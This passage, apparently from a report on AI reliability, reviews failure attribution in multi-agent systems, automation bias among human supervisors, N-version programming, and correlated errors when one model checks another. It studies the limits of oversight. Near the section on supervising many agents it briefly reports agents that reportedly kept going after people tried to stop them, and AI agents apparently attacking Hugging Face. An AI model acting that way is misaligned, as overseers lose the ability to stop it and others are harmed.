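In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents. The method found 8% of early errors in this system, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of late ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One explores and replans for so long that a mistake in its first plan may not show until later work fails. In the other two systems, accuracy varied little with the position of the error.

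An early error can also make later steps look worse than the error itself, which Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call *downstream contamination*. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover, which made those steps conspicuous. Their method, SOAP, first gives each step a score based on how a language model represents it internally. It then passes some of the suspicion back to the earlier steps on which later ones depend:

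new score = own score + γ × average score of dependent later steps

Suppose that in the hospital run, step 12 scores 0.9 and step 2 only 0.5. Nothing follows step 12, so its score stays at 0.9. If the steps that depend on step 2 average 0.7, and γ is 0.6, the score for step 2 rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.92, just above step 12. On the short Who&When runs, this correction raised step accuracy from 39% to 48%, which suggests that late symptoms do cause errors when each step is judged separately. On the long runs it made almost no difference.

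People also have to judge which step caused each failure in these benchmarks, and their judgments can be uncertain. Bi and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by causing the failures themselves. They took successful runs, inserted a fault into each and kept the 303 in which the fault made the task fail. Their program, AgentScope, turns a run into a graph of steps, checks it for ten kinds of failure and picks the one that best explains the bad result. It found the right step 28% to 31% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for a language model that simply read the whole run. When guesses within three steps of the right one were also counted, AgentScope succeeded about half the time.

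The large gap is partly due to the choice of comparison. When both methods used DeepSeek-V3.2, a judge that read one step at a time reached 18%, while AgentScope reached 33% to 35%. The inserted faults also came from the ten kinds that AgentScope checks for, which gives it an advantage it would not have with unfamiliar failures. On Who&When, AgentScope using GPT-5.1 did about as well as the best of the simpler methods.

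### Information that the answer leaves out

A model that names the wrong step may still contain information about the right one. Zheng and colleagues trained *probes*, simple formulas that use the numbers inside a model as it reads a run to estimate which step is at fault. With a small model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the faulty step in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best method of asking the model directly. On long runs, the probe found it in 29%, compared with 7%.

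They then changed the model's internal calculations to give the parts that attended to the faulty step more influence on the answer. Accuracy on the short runs rose to 30%. This suggests that the model could use some of the information, although the answer still did not reflect much of what the probe detected.

The probe had an advantage, however, because it learned from runs in which people had already marked the faulty step. It may have picked up regularities such as where in a run the error usually comes. The probed models were also small, with at most seven billion parameters. On the short runs, the large commercial models did about as well when asked directly as Qwen 7B did with a probe. The experiment does not show whether the larger models have a similar gap.

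### When several steps share the blame

These benchmarks assign each failure one decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16% were marked by all three experts, 28% by two and 56% by just one. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of a good plan. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

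In the hospital run, one expert might blame the reader for the date, and another might blame the coordinator for not asking for the month in words. A third might blame the checker, which at step 8 looked only for double bookings, before the messages went out and while the agents could still have changed every appointment.

Even a fixed rule does not settle which step to blame, because the benchmarks use different rules. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, which in this example is the reader's. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they would blame step 8 if checking deadlines was part of the checker's job. A method can therefore give a sensible answer that a benchmark counts as wrong.

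In and colleagues conclude that language models have scored badly mainly because the tests were flawed. They ranked the steps in each run by how many experts blamed each step, then compared this ranking with one based on a model's repeated answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

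This shows that the models can identify plausible causes, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Matching part of a ranked list is easier than naming one step, and 0.44 is far from a perfect match. Experts may also disagree because one of them overlooked something. When Chen and colleagues asked annotators to find a single step under a common definition, the annotators' agreement before discussion was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies are hard to compare because they measured agreement differently, but a clear definition probably removes some of the disagreement. Missing information also matters, since adding the agents' inputs greatly improved attribution.

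Sparrow and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a human and a machine fail because they follow two different good plans. Neither makes a mistake, so there is no first mistake to find. If either had switched to the other's plan, the mission would have succeeded, so both choices caused the failure in the same sense. A designer could prevent the failure by having one of them announce a plan and the other confirm it, but neither one's recorded steps would show that this rule was missing.

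### From single failures to failure modes

Engineers learn a system's failure modes and their triggers by diagnosing many separate failures. If the diagnoses are wrong, their list of failure modes will be wrong too. Suppose the hospital's agents fail 100 times, 60 because of a misread date and 40 because of a fault in the scheduler. If the team blames the scheduler for half of the misread dates, it will count 70 scheduling faults and 30 misread dates, and will probably work on the scheduler first.

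The team may also miss the trigger. A date like 25/12 can only mean 25 December, so the agents confuse the day and the month only when both numbers are 12 or lower. If the team blames the scheduler, these failures will seem to occur at random. Failure surfaces remain poorly understood partly because a team that records every failure may still learn little about the causes.

Reading the runs by hand is slow. In and colleagues' experts needed about 31 minutes for each long run. At that rate, one person could read about 15 runs in an eight-hour day and would need roughly 65 working days to read 1,000. Having a second person read every run would double the work, and the two readers would often disagree.

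To check a suspected cause, engineers can run the system again with a single change. The hospital could replace "12 March" with "3 December" at step 2 and let the agents continue from there. If Mr Young then gets an appointment in December, the misreading caused the failure. Agents vary from run to run, so the team would have to repeat both versions several times.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for doing such a re-run before blaming a failure on what an agent did earlier. The gain from re-runs has been small so far. When Chen and colleagues let their method re-run parts of the system, its step accuracy rose from 30% to 33%. But the method mostly replayed single steps, and they expect more from experiments that change several things in turn.

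## Studies of the people who supervise the machine

Most organisations rely on a person to watch the machine and step in before a failure does harm. In the formula for expected harm, *c*, the chance that someone catches a failure in time, depends largely on this person. Psychologists have tested how well people do this job, at first with students and pilots and more recently with doctors who get advice from AI.

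### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable. The operators are then left mostly with watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both jobs harder.

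An operator who takes over from the machine needs practice. When experienced operators change the setting of a process, they make few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched for years may be a beginner again when the plant behaves strangely and they have to take over. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Those who ran it by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to deal with a sudden fault has no time to do this.

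Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good control system may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

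The last problem she raised would remain even if operators never got bored. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if the computer was given the job because it can weigh more information than a person, and faster. Nobody can check such a computer's decisions as it makes them.

Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted about 1,800 works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by late 2016. Strauch, who had worked for the US agency that investigates transport accidents, thought the paper's concerns were as relevant as ever. But Bainbridge's paper contains no new experiment, and some of the evidence she reviewed favoured automation. In one pair of studies, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator. Her argument is best treated as a set of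 predictions that people who supervise a machine will miss its errors, will lose skill, and will cope worse with failures the more the machine does.

### Errors that supervisors miss

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the first prediction. They had 40 people fly a simple simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

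After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse at catching its misses than people with the changeable one. The researchers called this *complacency*. It disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people then detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. In these short sessions, people missed failures more because their attention was on something else than because they were unable to watch. Many supervisors also have something else to attend to, and the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash had a phone within reach.

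*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half also had the aid, which announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The table gives the average number of errors per student.

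| What the aid did | Events | Errors with the aid | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 3.92 | about 0 |
| All events | 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The zero follows from Skitka's totals, since students without an aid had no wrong instruction to obey. The scoring was also uneven, because any response to a silent event counted, even pressing the wrong button.

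Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They still made about 30% fewer errors overall, because the aid was right so often. In the terms used for failure surfaces, the aid added two failure modes but lowered the failure rate. Accounts of the experiment often leave out the drop in total errors. For example, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the 41%, the 3% and the 65% but not the totals.

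The aid's benefit depends on how often it fails. If students kept erring on about 6% of events when the aid was right and 53% when it was wrong, it would stop being useful once it was wrong about 22% of the time. In practice, students might become more careful as the aid's errors became more obvious.

On average, the students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable. Because they underestimated its reliability and still did not look at the gauges, blind faith in the aid does not explain the result well.

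Professional pilots behaved similarly in another simulator experiment described in Aviation Today. Nearly all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards the same pilots said the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Asking supervisors whether they would check is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

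### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The term *automation bias* covers both errors in Skitka's experiment: accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence, and missing what the machine did not flag. Most recent trials with doctors test only for the first error.

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience reduced the influence of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

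These comparisons show how much the advice mattered, but not whether the doctors would have done better without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) included cases without AI. In the study, 259 clinicians in nine US states decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. For the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time after seeing its prediction. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain a little of the drop.

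The same experiment tested an obvious remedy: hiding predictions that were likely to be wrong and showing a second group of clinicians the message "the model defers to you" instead. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians left more patients without a treatment they needed than when no AI was involved. Some may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. Designers would not expect this failure if they assumed that people judge as usual whenever the model withholds a prediction.

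Training does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. Doctors offered only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If all of the loss came from the three flawed cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. Both groups had the AI, so the trial did not measure how either would have done without it.

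Wrong advice from an AI can also change a doctor's treatment plan even when the doctor has read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes put a breast image in the correct category although the AI's estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. A hospital that checked only how its doctors classified images would miss these changes.

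### When advice helps, and when people reject it

In most of these experiments the researchers planted the errors, often in a third or a half of the cases. A real product that failed so often would probably not stay in use. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) instead used a model's own mistakes in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, which by itself was right in 65% to 80% of the cases, depending on the format of its answer.

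Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. A bare diagnosis, or a list of five possible ones, brought no clear improvement. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it about 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning, but 63% to 80% of the time if it came first in a list, although the list resembles how doctors normally reason and might have been expected to make them more critical. The advantage of showing the reasoning is less certain because GPT-4 was also right more often in that format. On the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning brought no significant benefit.

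Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends on details a designer can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors and deliberate errors in half the cases, some doctors saw a traffic light next to each of ChatGPT's recommendations, with a colour that showed how accurate three other language models rated it. Doctors who saw the light and a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The light would not help with a mistake that all the models shared.

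People may also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Cadets followed wrong advice from an AI in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged on their own whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. They mostly kept their first opinion. They switched to the AI's side in 67 of 560 assessments, abandoning a correct judgement in 38 and correcting a wrong one in 29.

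### What an imperfect supervisor is worth

Automation bias can be severe even in a system that makes fewer errors than before. Suppose a person working alone makes 4 errors in 100 cases and a machine makes 2. A supervisor who catches 80% of the machine's errors leaves 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 errors per 100. One who catches only 20% leaves 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is still fewer than the machine makes alone and less than half as many as the person made.

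This assumes that supervisors never overrule the machine when it is right. If *c* is the share of its errors that they catch and correct, and *w* the share of its right answers that they wrongly overrule, then

errors per 100 cases = 2 × (1 − c) + 98 × w

If supervisors wrongly overrule 1% of right answers (*w* = 1%), the attentive one leaves 1.4 errors. The inattentive one leaves 2.6, more than there would be with no supervisor. To be useful, the attentive supervisor must wrongly overrule fewer than about one right answer in 61, and the inattentive one fewer than about one in 245. This requirement puts numbers on Bainbridge's impossible task, and it gets stricter as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil.

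A catch rate of 80% may also be optimistic. The students in Skitka's experiment noticed 59% of the events the aid failed to report and resisted 35% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges clearly showed what was happening. In medicine, a machine's errors may be concentrated in the difficult cases, where the doctor is also likely to be wrong. A supervisor who gets 96% of all cases right could easily get only half of the difficult ones right. A supervisor who rejects a wrong diagnosis must still find the correct one.

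The arithmetic covers the number of errors, not the harm they do. If the machine's 2 errors are ones a person would never make, such as giving a child an adult's dose, a hospital may reasonably prefer the person's 4 errors.

### Skills lost and skills never learned

Bainbridge expected the first generation of supervisors to manage fairly well because they had once done the work by hand. Later generations would lack that experience. Her argument contains two predictions, that experts get worse and that beginners never become experts, and there is now some evidence on each.

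Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

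A fall of six percentage points in so short a time would be alarming if the doctors had lost skill, but other things changed between the two periods being compared. The centres carried out about 1,380 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. In the examinations with AI, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Unless the AI made detection worse, something besides lost skill probably lowered the rate, such as patients having fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but could not adjust for factors they had not recorded. The result is a good reason to run a trial that randomly assigns some doctors to use AI for several months and then tests all the doctors without it.

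In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to do one short coding task with a software library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, taken without AI, that group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group finished the task slightly sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

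Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the better scorers may already have been the more curious ones. The quiz was also given the same day, so it doesn't measure how much either group would know after a year of work, by which time the programmers with AI might have built more and met more problems.

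In both studies the harm appears only when people have to work without the machine. But supervisors also need the lost skills to recognise a bad answer while the machine is in use, so *c* may fall slowly even if the machine stays the same. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She added that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to do anything.

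### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

If supervision fails because people are out of touch with the work, it should fail more badly as a machine takes over more of that work. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this by combining the results of 18 experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014). With more automation, people performed better and had less work while everything functioned, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Human factors researchers nicknamed this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder.

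The damage was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In a hospital, this would be the difference between a program that lists patients by urgency and one that also picks their appointments. A clerk who gets only the list still has to think about each patient, and may notice that one is ranked wrongly.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the trade-off extends to real workplaces. They tested professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room, with different amounts of automation, and did not find it. Such operators might avoid the trade-off because they have years of training, written procedures, colleagues nearby and many sources of information about the plant, while volunteers in a laboratory may have one screen and an hour's practice.

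Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same journal that the experiment was not a proper test. They argued that it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed the operators' awareness of the situation badly and perhaps had too few participants to detect the effect. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the effect.

The objection about routine performance is serious, because a study cannot detect a trade-off if it measures only one side of it. A null result from a small group is also weak evidence that an effect does not exist. But the reply does not show that the effect occurs in control rooms. The 18 experiments support it for people doing fairly simple simulated tasks, and whether it holds for trained crews remains open.

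In 2023 Skraaning and Jamieson argued that the field's idea of automation failure was too narrow. Cooke describes their broader view in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*. It includes simple breakdowns of the automation, misunderstandings between people and automation, and "systemic" failures, in which the automation works as designed but gets false data from another part of the system, as happened to the pilots of the 737 MAX. Cooke agrees and goes further, arguing that researchers should study how a whole group of people and machines responds to a failure, because one operator facing one machine is rare in places such as power stations.

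If they are right, the disagreement with Onnasch and colleagues is partly about what to measure. In a typical laboratory experiment, the aid gives a wrong answer and other instruments show the correct information. But when a sensor fails, an operator may see several displays that agree and are all wrong, and paying closer attention would not help much.

### One person and many fast agents

Nearly all these experiments test one person using one machine on one case at a time. A doctor, for example, reads a patient's record, sees a recommendation and decides what to do, and nothing happens to the patient before the doctor decides. But someone supervising AI agents may have dozens working at once, each taking steps that depend on earlier ones.

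Suppose one person supervises 20 agents that each take one action a minute, for a total of 1,200 actions an hour. If checking an action takes 30 seconds, the person can check 120 an hour, or 10%. A supervisor who catches 80% of the errors in the actions they check will catch only 8% of all errors. If software could pick out the riskiest tenth of the actions, and that tenth contained half of the errors, the supervisor would catch 40%. But the supervisor would then depend on the software as Bainbridge's operators depended on their alarm.

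These numbers are invented, and the experiments provide little data to replace them. None measured how the share of errors a person catches changes between supervising one agent and 20, or how long a person takes to resume following one agent's work after looking at another's. Results from doctors who met an error in every second case also can't show how alert a person stays when errors come once in 500 actions. Complacency appeared only when people had other tasks, which suggests that more agents would make it worse, but this finding comes from half-hour sessions with a simple simulator. A person may also catch an error too late, after the agent has sent the message or deleted the file, and some agents have reportedly carried on after people tried to stop them.

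People may also treat an intelligent machine differently from a simple one. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three controlled a simulated reconnaissance aircraft, with an actor playing an AI team member. When a display failed, the two real participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the "AI" misunderstood them, they could succeed only by repeating their request, and many went on to the next target without a photograph. Some thought they must have made the mistake themselves, because the AI should know the task better than they did.

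A company could plant known errors in its agents' work, count how many its supervisors catch, and repeat the test with more or fewer agents. The planted errors would have to be rare, because a supervisor who expects frequent tests may check more carefully than one who does not. Bainbridge also warned that operators will not trust a system if someone raises its failure rate to keep them alert.

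## Studies of errors that many machines make together

When one supervisor misses an error, a colleague may still catch it, because people tend to make different mistakes at different times. Copies of one program offer less protection because they are prone to failing together in the same way. Sparrow and colleagues warned of these "coherent failures" but did not measure them. The closest measurements come from experiments in which researchers give separately made programs or AI models the same task and count how often they fail together.

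### The same average with a much worse day

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 machines, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on any given day. The average is then 0.1 failures a day. If the failures are independent, one machine fails about every ten days, and two or more fail on the same day less than twice a year. If the machines always fail together, the average is the same, but all 1,000 fail on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

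A crew that can repair five machines a day would have more work than it could handle about once in two million years if failures were independent, but coherent failures would leave it with 995 unrepaired machines on the first day they occurred. A thousand failures at once may also do more than a thousand times the harm of one, because no working machines are left to take over.

A record without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability when machines fail together. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one machine running for one day counts as a trial, a thousand machines that fail independently complete 30,000 trials in a month. If the machines fail only together, each day is a single trial however many are running, and collecting the same evidence takes 82 years.

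Most real fleets fall between the two cases. Identical machines share their flaws, but an odd shadow on the road triggers a flaw in one car at a time. A service outage or a faulty update can affect every car at once, and a shared cause has stopped robotaxis across San Francisco. Copies can also lead one another to fail, as AI agents apparently did when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. People sometimes fail together too, for example when they all learned from the same faulty manual.

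Scharre described the danger to a whole armed force in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), two years before the IDA paper. In his account, the damage a weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long someone takes to correct it after it starts to fail. A soldier who approves each shot can stop after the first wrong target. A weapon that picks its own targets might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type might do so at the same time. Scharre called the worst case "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. It could start with a software error, an unexpected situation, a hacker, or an enemy who has learned how to provoke the weapons.

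Autonomous weapons hardly existed in 2016, so Scharre had no failures to count. He accepted that soldiers kill their own side by mistake and that machines may do better under normal conditions. He therefore focused on how far a failure could spread and whether people could stop it, and said little about how often failures would occur.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have long tried to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, a computer runs several such programs side by side and accepts the majority's answer. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in 100 million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings.

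Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such failures are independent. They gave 27 students at universities in Virginia and California the same description of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student wrote a program separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

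Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in 1,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

A program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs. A program written in California failed on all of them, although it failed only 936 times in total. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

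Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. The program had to check whether three radar points lay on a straight line. The angle at any one of three such points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Ordinary testing may also remove random slips and leave the mistakes that many people make.

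### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the student programmers' methods were too casual, the 200 tests too few and the program too small. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which two programs rarely contained an identical fault.

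Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written in about 1990, that the UCLA team had counted identical faults instead of joint failures. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, faults that looked unrelated had also made students' programs fail on the same input. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left its programmers little room to differ. They also noted that results from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities had contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, and that one of their critics had helped analyze those results.

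The reply gives one side's account, but the NASA result strongly supports it on the narrow question of independence. The critics were right that students and short programs don't represent industry well. Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the program they had tested.

They also did not claim that voting was useless. An average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while an average team of three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that a team would have failed about once. Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but an engineer who assumed independence would have predicted a factor of more than 600.

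Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that extremely reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, independence predicts one joint failure in a trillion runs, and confirming that rate would take about three trillion runs without a joint failure.

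### The same task for AI agents

N-version programming remained rare partly because paying several teams is expensive. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models. Each agent wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests.

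| In a million tests | Students (Knight and Leveson) | AI agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such tests expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often on their own than the students' did, but voting helped them less, cutting their average failures by a factor of about three. Of the 17,296 possible teams of three, 11,844, or about two-thirds, never failed. The averages imply that the other teams failed about 416 times each, slightly more than a typical program does alone, presumably because two of their three programs shared a flaw.

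Writing the programs in different languages hardly reduced shared failures. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Only 429 inputs made two or more programs fail when all languages were counted together, so at least 416 inputs made two or more programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had not blamed the same document for their students' shared mistakes. If ambiguity is the cause, rewriting the unclear passage would help more than adding a fourth program.

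A broader test gave a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 224 contest programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for these shared errors, because contest problems are precisely described and have a single correct behaviour.

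### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models using the published answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On the HELM leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

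Random picking is a weak standard of comparison because a good exam question has a tempting wrong answer, which two people may both choose independently. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare, so their figures don't show that models share errors more often than people do.

They also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using another measure that, like kappa, counts only agreement beyond chance. Agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, and chance agreement is that probability for two independent models of the same accuracy, so high accuracy alone does not make two models count as similar.

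The trend has several possible causes. As models improve, they may stop making careless mistakes but still fail questions that are hard for all of them. Companies may also train their models on much the same text. A less worrying possibility is that the answer key is wrong, so good models appear to share an error when they are all correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same answer. Someone would have to check that question by hand before counting it as a shared failure.

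Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for the fact that some wrong answers tempt many models. For each pair among 38 newer models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. The pairs still shared more wrong answers than this predicted. But their estimate of chance relies on each model's overall error rate, so part of the excess may only mean that some questions are hard for every model. People who depend on the models are still exposed to these shared failures, whatever the cause.

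### One machine that checks another

Developers often use a second model to check the first because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce. Suppose each model errs in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both err in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the second errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, both err in 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of cases, 12 times as many. The second model is then right in 40% of the cases where the first errs, down from 95%, although each model still errs in only 5% of cases overall.

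When both models are wrong, they may still disagree, which would alert someone. Kim and colleagues found that on HELM, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. If that rate applied to these two models, they would agree on a wrong answer in 3% × 0.6 = 1.8% of cases, and no disagreement would alert anyone. With independent errors and three equally likely wrong answers, the figure would be about 0.08%.

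Kim and colleagues had one model mark the answers of others. It overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and it marked more accurate models too harshly. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

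In these experiments the judge had to rely on its own knowledge. A checker that runs a program, looks up a booking or compares a dose with a fixed limit uses other information, and may catch errors that a second opinion would miss.

### Whether different models help

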